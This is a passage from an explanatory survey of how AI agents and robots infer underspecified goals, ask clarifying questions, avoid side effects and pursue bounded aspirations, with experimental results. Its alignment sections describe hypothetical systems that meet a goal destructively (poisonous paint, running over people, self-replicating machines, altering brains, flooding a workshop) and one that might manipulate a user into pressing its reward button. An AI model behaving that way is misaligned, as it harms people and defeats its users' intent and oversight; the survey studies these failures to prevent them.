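The part in brackets measures how much the interpretations differ on what to do next. The last term measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew the goal. If the bracketed part is above 0.25, the agent asks the customer. If it isn't, but the last term is above 0.20, the agent checks the records or the rules. Otherwise it acts. The agent considers asking first because the goal may determine what it needs to look up.

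Suppose three of the five interpretations point with certainty to a 3 p.m. flight and two to a 6 p.m. flight. The average distribution is 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms). All of this entropy comes from disagreement between the interpretations, so the agent asks the user. Suppose instead that all five point to the same flight, but each assigns equal probability to changing the ticket and to refusing, because the fare may not allow changes. The disagreement is 0 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.69, so the agent checks the fare rules. Interpretations that lead to the same next action never trigger a question, even if they differ in other ways.

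The researchers tested ProUR on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, using the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent. They trained an even smaller model to write the questions.

| Version | Success | Total steps | Questions to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 17.4% | 28.9 | – |
| Only asks | 25.2% | 23.2 | 2.0 |
| Only checks | 22.9% | 30.7 | 0 |
| ProUR | 28.2% | 21.3 | 2.2 |

ProUR achieved its higher success rate while asking about as many questions as the version that only asks. Which source matters more depends on the task. The version that only checks did best on airline tasks, at 30.0%, but on shop tasks it reached only 15.7%, slightly below the plain agent. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ProUR raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. A language model played the customers, so the experiment didn't measure how much real people would mind the questions.

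### Updating goals through dialogue

A multiple-choice question limits the user to the robot's options, but in an open conversation the user can say anything, and the robot has to work out what each remark implies about the goal. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule for this, as CLIPS did, but with goals written in ordinary language. For each goal, the program tells a language model to play a person who has that goal and reads off the probability that this person would say what the user said.

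The program also includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. Suppose the other goals on the list are cocoa and noodles, and all three start out equally likely. The user asks for "something sweet", and the model gives these words a probability of 0.020 if the goal is cocoa, 0.001 if it is noodles and 0.004 if it is unspecified. Dividing each by the total gives 0.80, 0.04 and 0.16, so cocoa is the best guess. If the user instead asks for "something refreshing", the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003. The unspecified goal then leads with 0.6, which suggests that the right goal is missing from the list. Before acting, the program has a language model propose more goals. Most methods for weighing several readings have no such warning sign.

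On multiple-choice questions where the list always contained the right answer, Llama 3-8B ranked it first 94.4% of the time. Adding the unspecified goal lowered this only to 93.2%. GPT-4o-mini then simulated users with ten shopping tasks and five household tasks, such as gathering ingredients for a gluten-free cake. Human judges rated the results higher than those of a version that asked a language model for the most likely goal instead of calculating probabilities. But they saw no significant improvement over a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation so far.

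The list may still be useful for deciding when to ask, since it shows how uncertain the robot is. This experiment didn't test that use, because the robot asked a question in every round, up to a limit of 20, which may be more than a real user would tolerate.

### Questions that agents plan but never ask

Agents can also ask too little, even when they know what is unclear. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) studied agents that turn requests into database queries. A request to "rank the products", for example, leaves out what to rank them by. The agent could explore the database and question a simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.8 acted as both the agent and the user. On 171 tasks with an average of 3.6 annotated ambiguities, the researchers told the agent to list its questions, then ask them. It listed 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, often because it became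 confident enough after a few answers to write the query without asking the rest.

Forcing the agent to ask more questions improves accuracy but is inefficient. When the researchers raised the required number from two to ten, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 88.9%, which works out to more than 30 extra questions for each additional correct answer. Of the ten required questions, an average of 2.9 concerned unimportant details and 1.8 had no answer in the task description.

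Their remedy, PlanPool, stores the planned questions in a list outside the conversation. The agent can add questions or deliberately drop them, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty. The table compares PlanPool with an agent that can ask questions at any time and with one that has only the instruction to plan. A silent failure is a wrong answer given after the agent left at least one annotated ambiguity unaddressed. The second set has 225 tasks.

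| Tasks | Method | Correct | Ambiguities addressed | Silent failures | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Asks freely | 74.3% | 73.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| First set | Told to plan | 79.5% | 80.8% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| First set | PlanPool | 81.3% | 87.5% | 8.2% | 4.2 |
| Second set | Asks freely | 67.1% | 68.6% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
| Second set | Told to plan | 69.8% | 78.8% | 11.1% | 2.9 |
| Second set | PlanPool | 67.1% | 84.6% | 8.4% | 3.6 |

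PlanPool more than halved the silent failures in both sets. But in the second set, users answered 1.6 more questions per task than with the agent that asked freely, and the share of correct answers stayed the same. The other failures, in which the agent asked about every annotated ambiguity and still got the query wrong, rose from 13.8% to 24.5%, even though the researchers had kept only tasks that the agent could solve when it received all the clarifications in advance. Asking the right question doesn't ensure that the agent gets a useful answer or applies it correctly.

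Giving an agent all the information from the database at the start didn't remove the need for questions either. The agent asked fewer questions and made more errors in both sets. The researchers suggest that the extra evidence made it confident too early.

### Offering plans that differ

A question helps only if the robot can identify what to ask about. Otherwise, it can show the user several complete plans. A plan can also reveal a side effect the user hadn't thought to rule out. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) studies how to choose a small set of plans likely to include one the user wants. A larger set is more likely to include one, but it takes longer to compute and gives the user more to read.

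If the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences, it looks for plans that differ from each other. The simplest measure compares the sets of actions A(p) and A(p′) in two plans:

distance = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|.

Suppose two plans both place the plate and place the fork, but one then lights a candle and the other folds a napkin. The plans share two of the four distinct actions they use between them, so their distance is 0.5. A second measure applies the same formula to causal links, which record that one action makes a fact true and another action needs it. A third compares the plans' states step by step. Two plans with no actions in common can still be fairly close by this measure if they pass through similar states.

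The approach assumes that users are less likely to rate two very different plans equally. If so, offering different plans can make it more likely that one of them is a favorite. Suppose a user likes two of five plans best, two less and one least. A pair of equally liked plans includes a favorite half the time, while a pair of unequally liked plans does so three quarters of the time. The assumption can fail because fetching the plate with the left arm instead of the right counts as a different action, but few users would care.

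The planner must then find k plans that are all at least a distance d apart. The researchers tested this on six delivery problems with a planner that searches for one plan at a time and requires each to differ enough from the earlier ones. On the hardest problem, it needed about three minutes per plan under the action measure, while random search needed about 100 minutes. Its sets were also several times more diverse on average. But requiring large differences leaves few plans to choose from. On the easiest problem, the planner found 28 plans whose causal links differed by at least 0.01, but only three that differed by at least 0.5. Differences in actions were the hardest to achieve.

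A planner can also make a plan "different" by adding pointless steps. To prevent this, a second planner, LPG-d, can require each plan in a pair to contribute a minimum share of the difference. With this rule, LPG-d solved 211 of 266 combinations of k and d on a large satellite-scheduling problem, in 12 seconds on average.

If the planner knows part of the user's preferences, it can choose the set more precisely. Suppose the user cares about time and cost but hasn't said how much each matters. The score of a plan p is

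V(p, w) = w · time(p) + (1 − w) · cost(p),

where a lower score is better and w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The *integrated convex preference* of a set of plans is the expected score of the plan the user would pick from it, averaged over the possible values of w. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, there are seven plans. The cheapest takes 12 units of time and costs 5, the fastest takes 4 and costs 25, and a middle one takes 7 and costs 15. If all values of w are equally likely, the expected scores are as follows.

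| Plans offered | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Cheapest | 8.50 |
| Cheapest and fastest | 7.36 |
| Cheapest, fastest and middle | 7.32 |
| All seven | 7.32 |

The second plan brings most of the benefit. The third adds very little because it is the best choice only if w lies between 0.67 and 0.77. The other four are not the best choice for any w, so showing them would only give the user more to read.

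Nguyen and colleagues propose building such a set one plan at a time, checking how much each plan would improve the set as a whole. A more obvious method is to draw a few random values of w and find the best plan for each, but the cheapest plan is best whenever w is below 0.67, so three random values would all lead to that plan about 30% of the time.

### Showing the alternatives afterwards

When the output is text or code, an agent can answer several readings at once. Saparina and Lapata train a model to give up to five readings in a single reply, each with its own answer. A request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" produces two database queries, one that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers. The user picks an answer without a further exchange. This suits requests that take little effort to carry out more than once, but not physical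 tasks where the readings conflict, such as when a robot can put a cup on only one side of the teapot.

An agent can also finish one version of a task and then show which choices it made. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, but some of the students live out of state. The teacher checks the agent's steps and sees no mistake, because none of the steps shows that there is a different price for non-residents.

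The researchers tested a display of such alternatives on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each participant stated a belief about a research question before and after reading AI-generated data analysis. In one condition, the researchers showed only the analysis with the highest or lowest result of nine defensible ones. In the other, they showed three or all nine of the analyses, along with the choices behind each. Participants who saw several analyses relied less on extreme results, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Few participants suggested specific alternatives on their own when asked what they would try next.

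The display avoided interrupting users, but participants found several analyses more demanding to read than one. Going from three analyses to nine had diminishing returns, and participants reported slightly more productive thinking with three. The method also depends on the agent pausing before any step that it can't undo. The teacher could have corrected the ticket price before the purchase, but showing alternatives is of little use after the metal bowl has been microwaved.

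## Requirements the user left out or did not mean

Showing users several plans can reveal a requirement they forgot to state, but most instructions leave out too many requirements to catch this way. A standard example in AI alignment is a request that a powerful AI system paint all the cars on Earth pink. Several outcomes fit these words that no user would want:

- The system paints everything pink, in case some unfamiliar object counts as a car.
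- It paints the cars white, because white paint is cheaper, and shines pink light on them.
- It uses poisonous paint, or runs over people who stand between the painter and a car.
- It builds self-replicating machines that go on multiplying after they have painted the last car.

The system misidentified the goal in the case of the white cars, since the user didn't mean cars that only look pink under special lighting. In the other cases, every car is pink, and the damage comes from how the system did the job or what else it changed. *Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, separates three problems: recognizing the outcomes that fulfill the task, finding a plan without bad side effects, and letting the user verify that the plan is acceptable.

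A precise, limited goal can still leave out requirements the user cares about. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an enchanted broomstick has to make a cauldron at least 90% full by 1 p.m., with a probability of at least 95%. Flooding the whole workshop would satisfy this goal. One remedy is to tell the system to change as little as possible beyond the task, since "a big change" may be easier to define than "a bad change". But a system that minimizes change might try to freeze everything within reach or, if its task were to paint cars pink, alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new color. Another remedy is milder optimization, in which the system stops once the job is done well enough.

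### Staying close to the examples

A designer who can't define a goal in words can show the system examples. Suppose the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers". A conservative concept boundary is a fairly simple rule that admits as few things as possible, such as "odd numbers from 3 to 19" or "primes from 3 to 19". A list of the four examples would admit even less, but it isn't a simple rule and would exclude every new case.

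The table compares these rules on the numbers from 1 to 30. Each of the last two columns gives precision and then coverage, the first column for a user who meant odd numbers and the second for a user who meant primes.

| Rule | Numbers allowed | User meant odd numbers | User meant primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 15 | 100%, 100% | 60%, 90% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 100%, 60% | 78%, 70% |
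| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 100%, 47% | 100%, 70% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 100%, 27% | 100%, 40% |

The narrower rules are safer for a user who meant primes, but they exclude many good answers. A conservative rule can still be wrong, since "odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes 9 and 15, which are not prime.

The loss of coverage may be worthwhile when a bad outcome is dangerous. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses the example of an AI system that learns to make burritos. If the designer labels a burrito containing botulinum toxin as bad, the system may still accept one containing ricin, and if the designer labels that one bad too, it may still accept one containing radioactive iodine. A conservative system instead stays close to the examples labeled good. If it has seen 20 safe burritos and makes a 21st much like them, it will probably leave out all three poisons, although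 nobody listed them. It may also refuse to make a bean burrito if all 20 contained beef.

The rule has to be about the burritos themselves, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one in a photograph. A designer can apply the same idea to plans by making the system prefer methods that resemble approved ones. The system would then cook the burrito instead of assembling it with nanotechnology, and could ask the user before taking any unusual step.

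In a discussion on Arbital, a commenter suggested instead estimating what "burrito" is likely to mean, then producing the object most likely to be one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment theorist, doubted that this is equivalent to conservatism. He described a system that is given examples of fresh burritos labeled good and stale ones labeled bad. If it learns a simple rule about freshness, the object most certain to satisfy that rule may be fresher than any real burrito. A conservative rule would keep the system's output close to the fresh burritos in its examples.

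Conservatism helps little when the user wants something unlike any of the examples. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses his work on extending concepts sensibly to such cases. For instance, a system that has learned to recognize hot dogs may encounter a new combination of sausage and bread. Extending the concept correctly would recover some of the coverage lost to conservatism, at the risk of lower precision if the extension is wrong.

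### When more than one simple rule fits

Suppose a designer trains a system on photographs of camouflaged tanks and of empty forests. The photographer happened to take every tank picture on a sunny day and every forest picture on a cloudy one. The intended concept could be "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" or "bright images", and all three fit the data perfectly. Alignment researchers call this an inductive ambiguity. Unlike in the earlier cases, the ambiguity comes from the examples rather than the wording.

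A system that chooses the simplest rule will learn to detect bright images, which is probably not what the designer wanted. A conservative system might require both a tank and sunshine. It would be right about every picture it accepted, whether the designer meant tanks or sunny days, but it would miss every tank under a cloudy sky. A third system would detect that several fairly simple rules fit and ask the designer about a case on which they disagree, such as a tank on a cloudy day. One answer would show whether the designer meant tanks, without any loss of coverage. To do this, the system must keep looking after it finds a rule that fits, even if the next rule is much more complicated.

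Some pairs of rules are harder to separate. Suppose one user holds objects up to a camera and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The button presses fit the rule "strawberries", but they also fit "whatever makes the second user press the button". Showing more objects doesn't help, because every press fits the second rule, including a press for a convincing plastic strawberry. A system that adopts the second rule might look for other ways to get the second user to press the button. A designer would have to prevent this by restricting which causes of the button presses the goal can refer to.

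### Asking about side effects

An agent with the right goal still needs to know what it may change while pursuing it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet, and sorts them into three groups. The agent may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It doesn't know whether it may change the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

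The agent first looks for the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The agent solves

maximize Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Further constraints ensure that the numbers x(s, a) describe a possible course of events. If the list contains every feature the user cares about, the resulting policy has no unwanted side effects. However, the rule may exclude many acceptable policies. Coverage can rise each time the user declares a feature free.

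In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and two of them also require moving a box, which could contain something fragile. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because no best route would involve them, whatever the user answered. To find the relevant features, the program first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature it is unsure about. It notes which features the best plan changes, forbids changes to some of them, and plans again, repeating this until no new features appear. In this example, it could skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features because it already knew their best plans.

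Suppose there is also a long detour that changes nothing, and the routes have these lengths:

| Route | Features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 8 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door | 10 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door | 11 |
| Around the boxes | Door | 13 |
| Detour | None | 20 |

The robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about two features. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best safe policy after the robot asks about the features in Q, when the features in C are the ones it may really change. The maximum regret of Q is

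MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum is over all other questions Q′ of the same size and all possible sets C. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. This is the usual minimax regret rule, not the PUnS criterion with a similar name. If each step costs 1, the six possible pairs give these results:

| Robot asks about | Worst case: the robot may change only | Steps after asking | Steps with the best question | Regret |
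|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Box 1 and door | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Carpet and either box | Box 1 and door | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Door and either box | Carpet | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Both boxes | Carpet | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to move a box is worthless without permission to open the door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets in random places. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it took much less time. A faster method that adds promising features one at a time fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. In the worst case, though, the program must solve a planning problem for every combination of relevant features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations.

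The robot may start without a plan that is known to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies how to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose both routes to the switch cross the same carpet, one also requires moving a box, and the other requires opening a door. The user permits crossing the carpet with probability 0.5, and moving the box and opening the door with probability 0.6 each. If the robot picks the route most likely to be safe and first asks about the action on it most likely to be permitted, it starts with the box or the door and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the carpet takes 1.7 on average, because a "no" rules out both routes.

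Both methods assume that the robot's model includes every feature the user cares about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents whose models are incomplete. An agent may dirty a rug by pushing a box across it because its model doesn't include the rug's condition. The agent can't ask about the rug, so the paper proposes learning from the user's feedback or changing the surroundings to prevent the damage.

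### When the user is wrong about the agent

Users may also omit a requirement because they expect the agent to act in a way that would meet it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The user expects the robot to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make tea with them, but doesn't know that this robot can't climb ladders. The leaves nearest to the robot are of low quality, and it will use them if it follows the shortest plan for "make tea".

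Under one definition, a stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some sequence of actions that achieves it but not the true goal. The specified set then contains a reachable outcome outside the intended set. Asking "Is that all you want?" is unlikely to help, because users don't think of alternatives they can't imagine. For example, nobody specifies that tea should contain water, but a user can easily answer "Would you mind if I made the tea without water?"

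The plan that the user had in mind provides the candidates for such questions. The robot simulates this plan in a model of what the user believes about it. The resulting state contains everything the user wanted, along with incidental facts such as the ladder's new position. The robot then follows these steps:

1. If it can achieve every fact in the expected state, it does so without asking anything.
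2. Otherwise, it asks about the facts one at a time, starting with those whose answers are likely to be most useful.
3. After a "yes", it checks whether it can still achieve the stated goal together with all the confirmed facts. If it can't, it reports that the task is impossible.
4. After a "no", it drops that fact. If it can now achieve the stated goal, the confirmed facts and all the facts it hasn't asked about, it stops asking and does so.

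To choose the order, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |length of the user's plan − L(f)|).

Here L(f) is the length of the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and f if the user's beliefs were true, and β measures how reliably users choose short plans. Suppose the user's plan has six actions, the shortest plan for tea with good leaves also has six, and β is 1. The difference is 0, so "good leaves" gets a weight of 1. If making tea with a warm kettle takes only three actions, "warm kettle" gets a weight of about 0.05, because wanting a warm kettle wouldn't explain the three extra actions. Using the ladder would explain them, so it also gets a high weight, and the robot still has to ask whether the ladder matters. In ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions.

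Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one condition from each goal and gave the simulated user some false beliefs about the actions.

| Domain | Facts the user might want | Problems solved without questions | Average questions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog (deliveries by truck) | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
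| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7–14.0 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rovers | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In the 13 problems where the robot asked no questions, it could recreate everything the user expected. Doing so guarantees a satisfactory result, but it may waste effort on incidental facts, and the reduced coverage could make the plan longer than necessary. When the robot had to ask, it often asked more questions than most people would tolerate. The method also needs an accurate model of the user's false beliefs, which a household robot is unlikely to have.

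### Testing language models on hidden goals

A language model might infer the missing goals without a formal procedure. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects the chatbot to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays from the checking account immediately and causes overdraft fees.

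The researchers generated 500 planning problems in five domains. In each, the simulated user had about four or five goals but gave the robot only about two. The four models received the robot's version of the problem, the user's mistaken version with the hidden goals removed, and a plan that would have achieved all the goals if the user's beliefs had been true. They then had to name every goal. None of them asked a question first, but the prompt required a final answer, so this is only weak evidence that they wouldn't ask in an ordinary conversation.

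In a second experiment, the researchers told three of the models to write questions, and another language model that knew the true goals answered them. The table compares the two models that completed most of the problems, before and after they received the answers. A response is fully correct if it contains every goal and nothing else.

| Domain | Gemma 4: hidden goals found | Gemma 4: fully correct | Qwen 3.5: hidden goals found | Qwen 3.5: fully correct |
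|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 49% → 55% | 20% → 18% | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 37% → 52% | 31% → 32% | 66% → 57% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 48% → 60% | 22% → 21% | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 51% | 12% → 11% |

When its questions were answered, Gemma found more hidden goals in every domain, but the share of fully correct responses rose substantially only in the blocks world. One reason is that both models more often added goals the user didn't have. The share of responses with invented goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An invented goal lowers coverage and may also make the robot do something the user didn't ask for.

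The simulated user makes these results hard to interpret. It sometimes listed all the goals, so the model had nothing to infer. At other times, it gave false information, such as claiming that the robot's list of goals was complete. Sikes and Sreedharan also tested only fairly small open-weight models, so the strongest current models may do better.

### Removing unintended detail

Users can also state requirements they do not mean. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. On the way to the room, the robot meets the patient in the hallway. If it treats every step as a constraint, it will go to the empty room before returning to the patient. The nurse mentioned the room only because the patient is usually there.

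Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe an interface that helps users remove such details in five phases:

1. **Describe:** The user explains the task in ordinary language.
2. **Trace:** The user builds a list of steps from a menu of actions.
3. **Filter:** A program removes any step that the planner would work out from the later ones. For example, delivering ibuprofen to a doctor already requires picking it up and finding the doctor. The user can restore removed steps or delete others.
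4. **Abstract:** For each remaining step, the user chooses whether the robot must perform that exact action or only achieve its result. If only the result matters, the robot could ask a nurse to deliver the ibuprofen.
5. **Group:** The user puts steps whose order doesn't matter into the same group.

The last three phases can each remove constraints and so raise coverage. Li and Porfirio tested the interface online with 61 people and a simulated hospital. They told about half the participants that the robot had to make sure the patient had ibuprofen and the doctor in intensive care had an X-ray file. The others chose their own tasks. The table shows the average number of steps users specified and the average length of the robot's resulting plan, including when the researchers moved objects.

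| Group | Measure | Original steps | Filtered by program | Checked by user | Abstracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Steps specified | 9.52 | 4.52 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Assigned task | Plan length | 22.29 | 20.05 | 19.71 | 19.05 |
| Assigned task | Plan length, objects moved | 25.10 | 19.62 | 20.95 | 17.76 |
| Own task | Steps specified | 5.93 | 3.10 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Own task | Plan length | 10.69 | 10.41 | 9.83 | 9.59 |
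| Own task | Plan length, objects moved | 11.52 | 10.41 | 9.83 | 9.52 |

The program removed about half of the steps. Unnecessary steps did little harm when the objects were in their original places, because users had written them with those places in mind. But after the researchers moved the objects, plans for the assigned task were 29% shorter with the abstracted instructions than with the original ones.

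Removing detail doesn't correct mistakes, so if a user names the wrong object, the program may keep the error. Of the 28 participants with an assigned task and usable data, 21 had instructions that achieved both goals after filtering, and the later phases didn't change that number. The figures for the assigned task include only those 21.

A step that the planner classifies as redundant may also matter to the user. Among participants who chose their own task, 40% restored at least one step that the program had removed. In the tea example, a similar filter might delete the step of fetching the good leaves if the robot's vocabulary doesn't distinguish good tea from bad. Only the user knows which part of the plan is incidental, the ladder or the leaves.

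The user's wording is also an unreliable guide. Of the 22 participants with their own task who used words such as "then" or "both", only 13 arranged any of their steps to match, even by a lenient measure. Some participants with the assigned task added an order, although the task had none. One thought it essential that patients get their medication before staff get files. Another didn't trust the robot to work out the details and said the procedure mattered more than the result. For that user, the steps were part of the intended set, and removing them would have lowered precision.

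## Goals as ranges of acceptable totals

Nearly all the planners described so far minimize or maximize a number, such as plan length, a penalty or an expected score. This makes a forgotten requirement more dangerous, because the plan with the best score may be extreme, like shining pink light on white cars to save on paint. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with no score to maximize. Instead, the user gives the agent acceptable ranges, which the project calls aspirations, for several measured quantities. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

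The project's main argument for ranges is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure usually stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent that maximizes GDP benefits from every way of raising GDP without raising prosperity. If it only has to keep GDP from falling, it can often succeed without using such methods, although nothing in the goal forbids them.

### A shopping list as linear constraints

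Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each on average. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the total cost in euros, the acceptable totals are those with

o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ o + a.

The average price, c / (o + a), is not linear, but multiplying both sides of the limit by the number of items gives a linear constraint. Four oranges and six apples for €9 meet the goal, and so do ten apples for €5. The agent has no reason to prefer the cheaper purchase unless the user lowers the limit.

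The agent plans in a Markov decision process without costs or rewards. When action a leads from state s to state s′, the function f(s, a, s′) gives the change in each of the d measured quantities. For example, buying two apples for €1 adds (0, 2, 1). The total τ is the sum of these changes over the whole task. A policy succeeds if its expected total lies in the aspiration set E₀. The goal therefore specifies a set of policies rather than a set of final outcomes, and a single run of a successful policy can end with a total outside E₀.

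The aspiration set must also be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. "Ten oranges or ten apples, but no mixture" doesn't qualify. Tossing a coin to choose between ten oranges and ten apples gives an expected total of five each, the same as always buying five of each, so the two policies satisfy the same goals about expected totals.

### Which totals are possible

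Before acting, the agent works out which expected totals it can still achieve from each state. At the end of the task, the only possible further change is zero. Working backwards, the set of possible totals after taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the set of totals possible from the next state. V(s) then contains everything the agent can achieve by choosing an action in s, or by randomizing among several. These sets have flat faces and corners, and each corner comes from a policy that never randomizes. There can be a great many corners, since even ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 such policies.

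Dima and colleagues therefore work with a simpler shape inside each set, called a simplex. A simplex is an interval for one quantity, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Its d + 1 corners are the expected totals of d + 1 reference policies. Suppose the four reference policies for the shopping trip give these results:

| Reference policy | Oranges | Apples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | €0 |
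| Buy only oranges | 20 | 0 | €16 |
| Buy only apples | 0 | 20 | €12 |
| Buy both at an expensive shop | 10 | 10 | €40 |

The point halfway between buying nothing and buying only apples is ten apples for €6, which meets the goal, so the algorithm can use this tetrahedron. A simplex contains only possible totals, but not all of them. The approximation can therefore lower coverage, but it doesn't allow any policy that the goal excludes. Dima and colleagues prove that if a goal is achievable, some set of reference policies gives a simplex that overlaps the goal.

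### Choosing an action and updating the target

In each state, the agent has a current target set, which starts as the aspiration set. It then follows these steps:

1. It picks one candidate action freely from all those available.
2. For each corner of the state's simplex, it picks another candidate whose possible totals lie between the target and that corner. These candidates can compensate for the free choice.
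3. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the target into the action's simplex, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit.
4. It calculates a probability for each candidate, so that the average of their targets stays inside the current target and the free choice is as likely as possible.
5. It draws an action and carries it out. Once it sees the new state, it shifts and shrinks the action's target again to fit that state's simplex.

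Suppose a robot should bring home between four and five apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 3/4, or stay at home. The market sells apples in packs of four, and the robot can buy one or two packs. Its expected total is between 4 and 8 if it walks, between 3 and 6 if it takes the bus, and 0 if it stays at home.

If the robot's free choice is the bus, the target of 4 to 5 already fits, so it takes the bus with certainty. The middle of the target, 4.5, is halfway between 3 and 6. If the bus arrives in time, the new middle is therefore halfway between 4 and 8, and the new target is 5.5 to 6.5. If the bus is late, the target shrinks to 0. These targets average 4.125 to 4.875, which is within the original target. No single purchase gives 5.5 to 6.5 apples, so the robot has to randomize. If its free choice is one pack, it buys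 one pack with probability 5/8 and two packs with probability 3/8, for an average of 5.5 apples.

If the robot chooses to walk, its target at the market is still 4 to 5 apples, and it can buy one pack. Both policies meet the goal, but the robot always brings home four apples if it walks, whereas if it takes the bus, it brings home none 25% of the time and eight 28% of the time.

### The guarantee and its cost

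Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm fulfills the goal whenever the aspiration set overlaps the simplex of the starting state. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, so it assumes that no state can recur. A designer can ensure this by including the time in the state and setting a deadline, but with 50 time steps, 1,000 states can become as many as 50,000. The guarantee also requires an accurate model. If the bus in fact arrives only half the time, the robot brings home 2.75 apples on average.

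The amount of computation needed for planning depends on the number of quantities, d, and on how precisely the program solves its equations. The table leaves out precision and covers only the case where the target is itself a simplex.

| Part of the method | Growth in computing time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | At most d⁴ times the number of actions | Proved |
| Updating the target after an action | At most d³ | Proved |
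| Evaluating one reference policy | Number of possible transitions | Follows from the backward calculation |
| Number of policies to try before finding suitable reference policies | Proportional to d on average | Conjectured |

Evidence for the conjecture comes from random problems with ten time steps and about a million possible endings. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities, d, from one to eight, and the average number of policies tried was always below 2d + 1. For three quantities, the average was therefore below seven, when at least four policies are necessary. They expect the same result only in other "sufficiently well-behaved" random problems, so a practical task could be much harder.

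Even a running time proportional to the number of transitions can be impractical. This method evaluates its reference policies in every state, and there may be millions of states, whereas classical planners try to search only a small part of them. Dima and colleagues suggest that learning could replace the exact calculation in larger problems. But the learned values have to be more accurate here than for a maximizer. An agent that underestimates every value by 20% can still identify the best action, but it will miss a target of 4 to 5.

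One variant cuts off the parts of a target that don't fit instead of shrinking the whole target. This leaves more acceptable totals for later steps, but each cut can add faces to the target, and the number of corners may grow rapidly.

### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Many policies usually meet an aspiration, so the agent can use its free choice of candidates to favor safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria:

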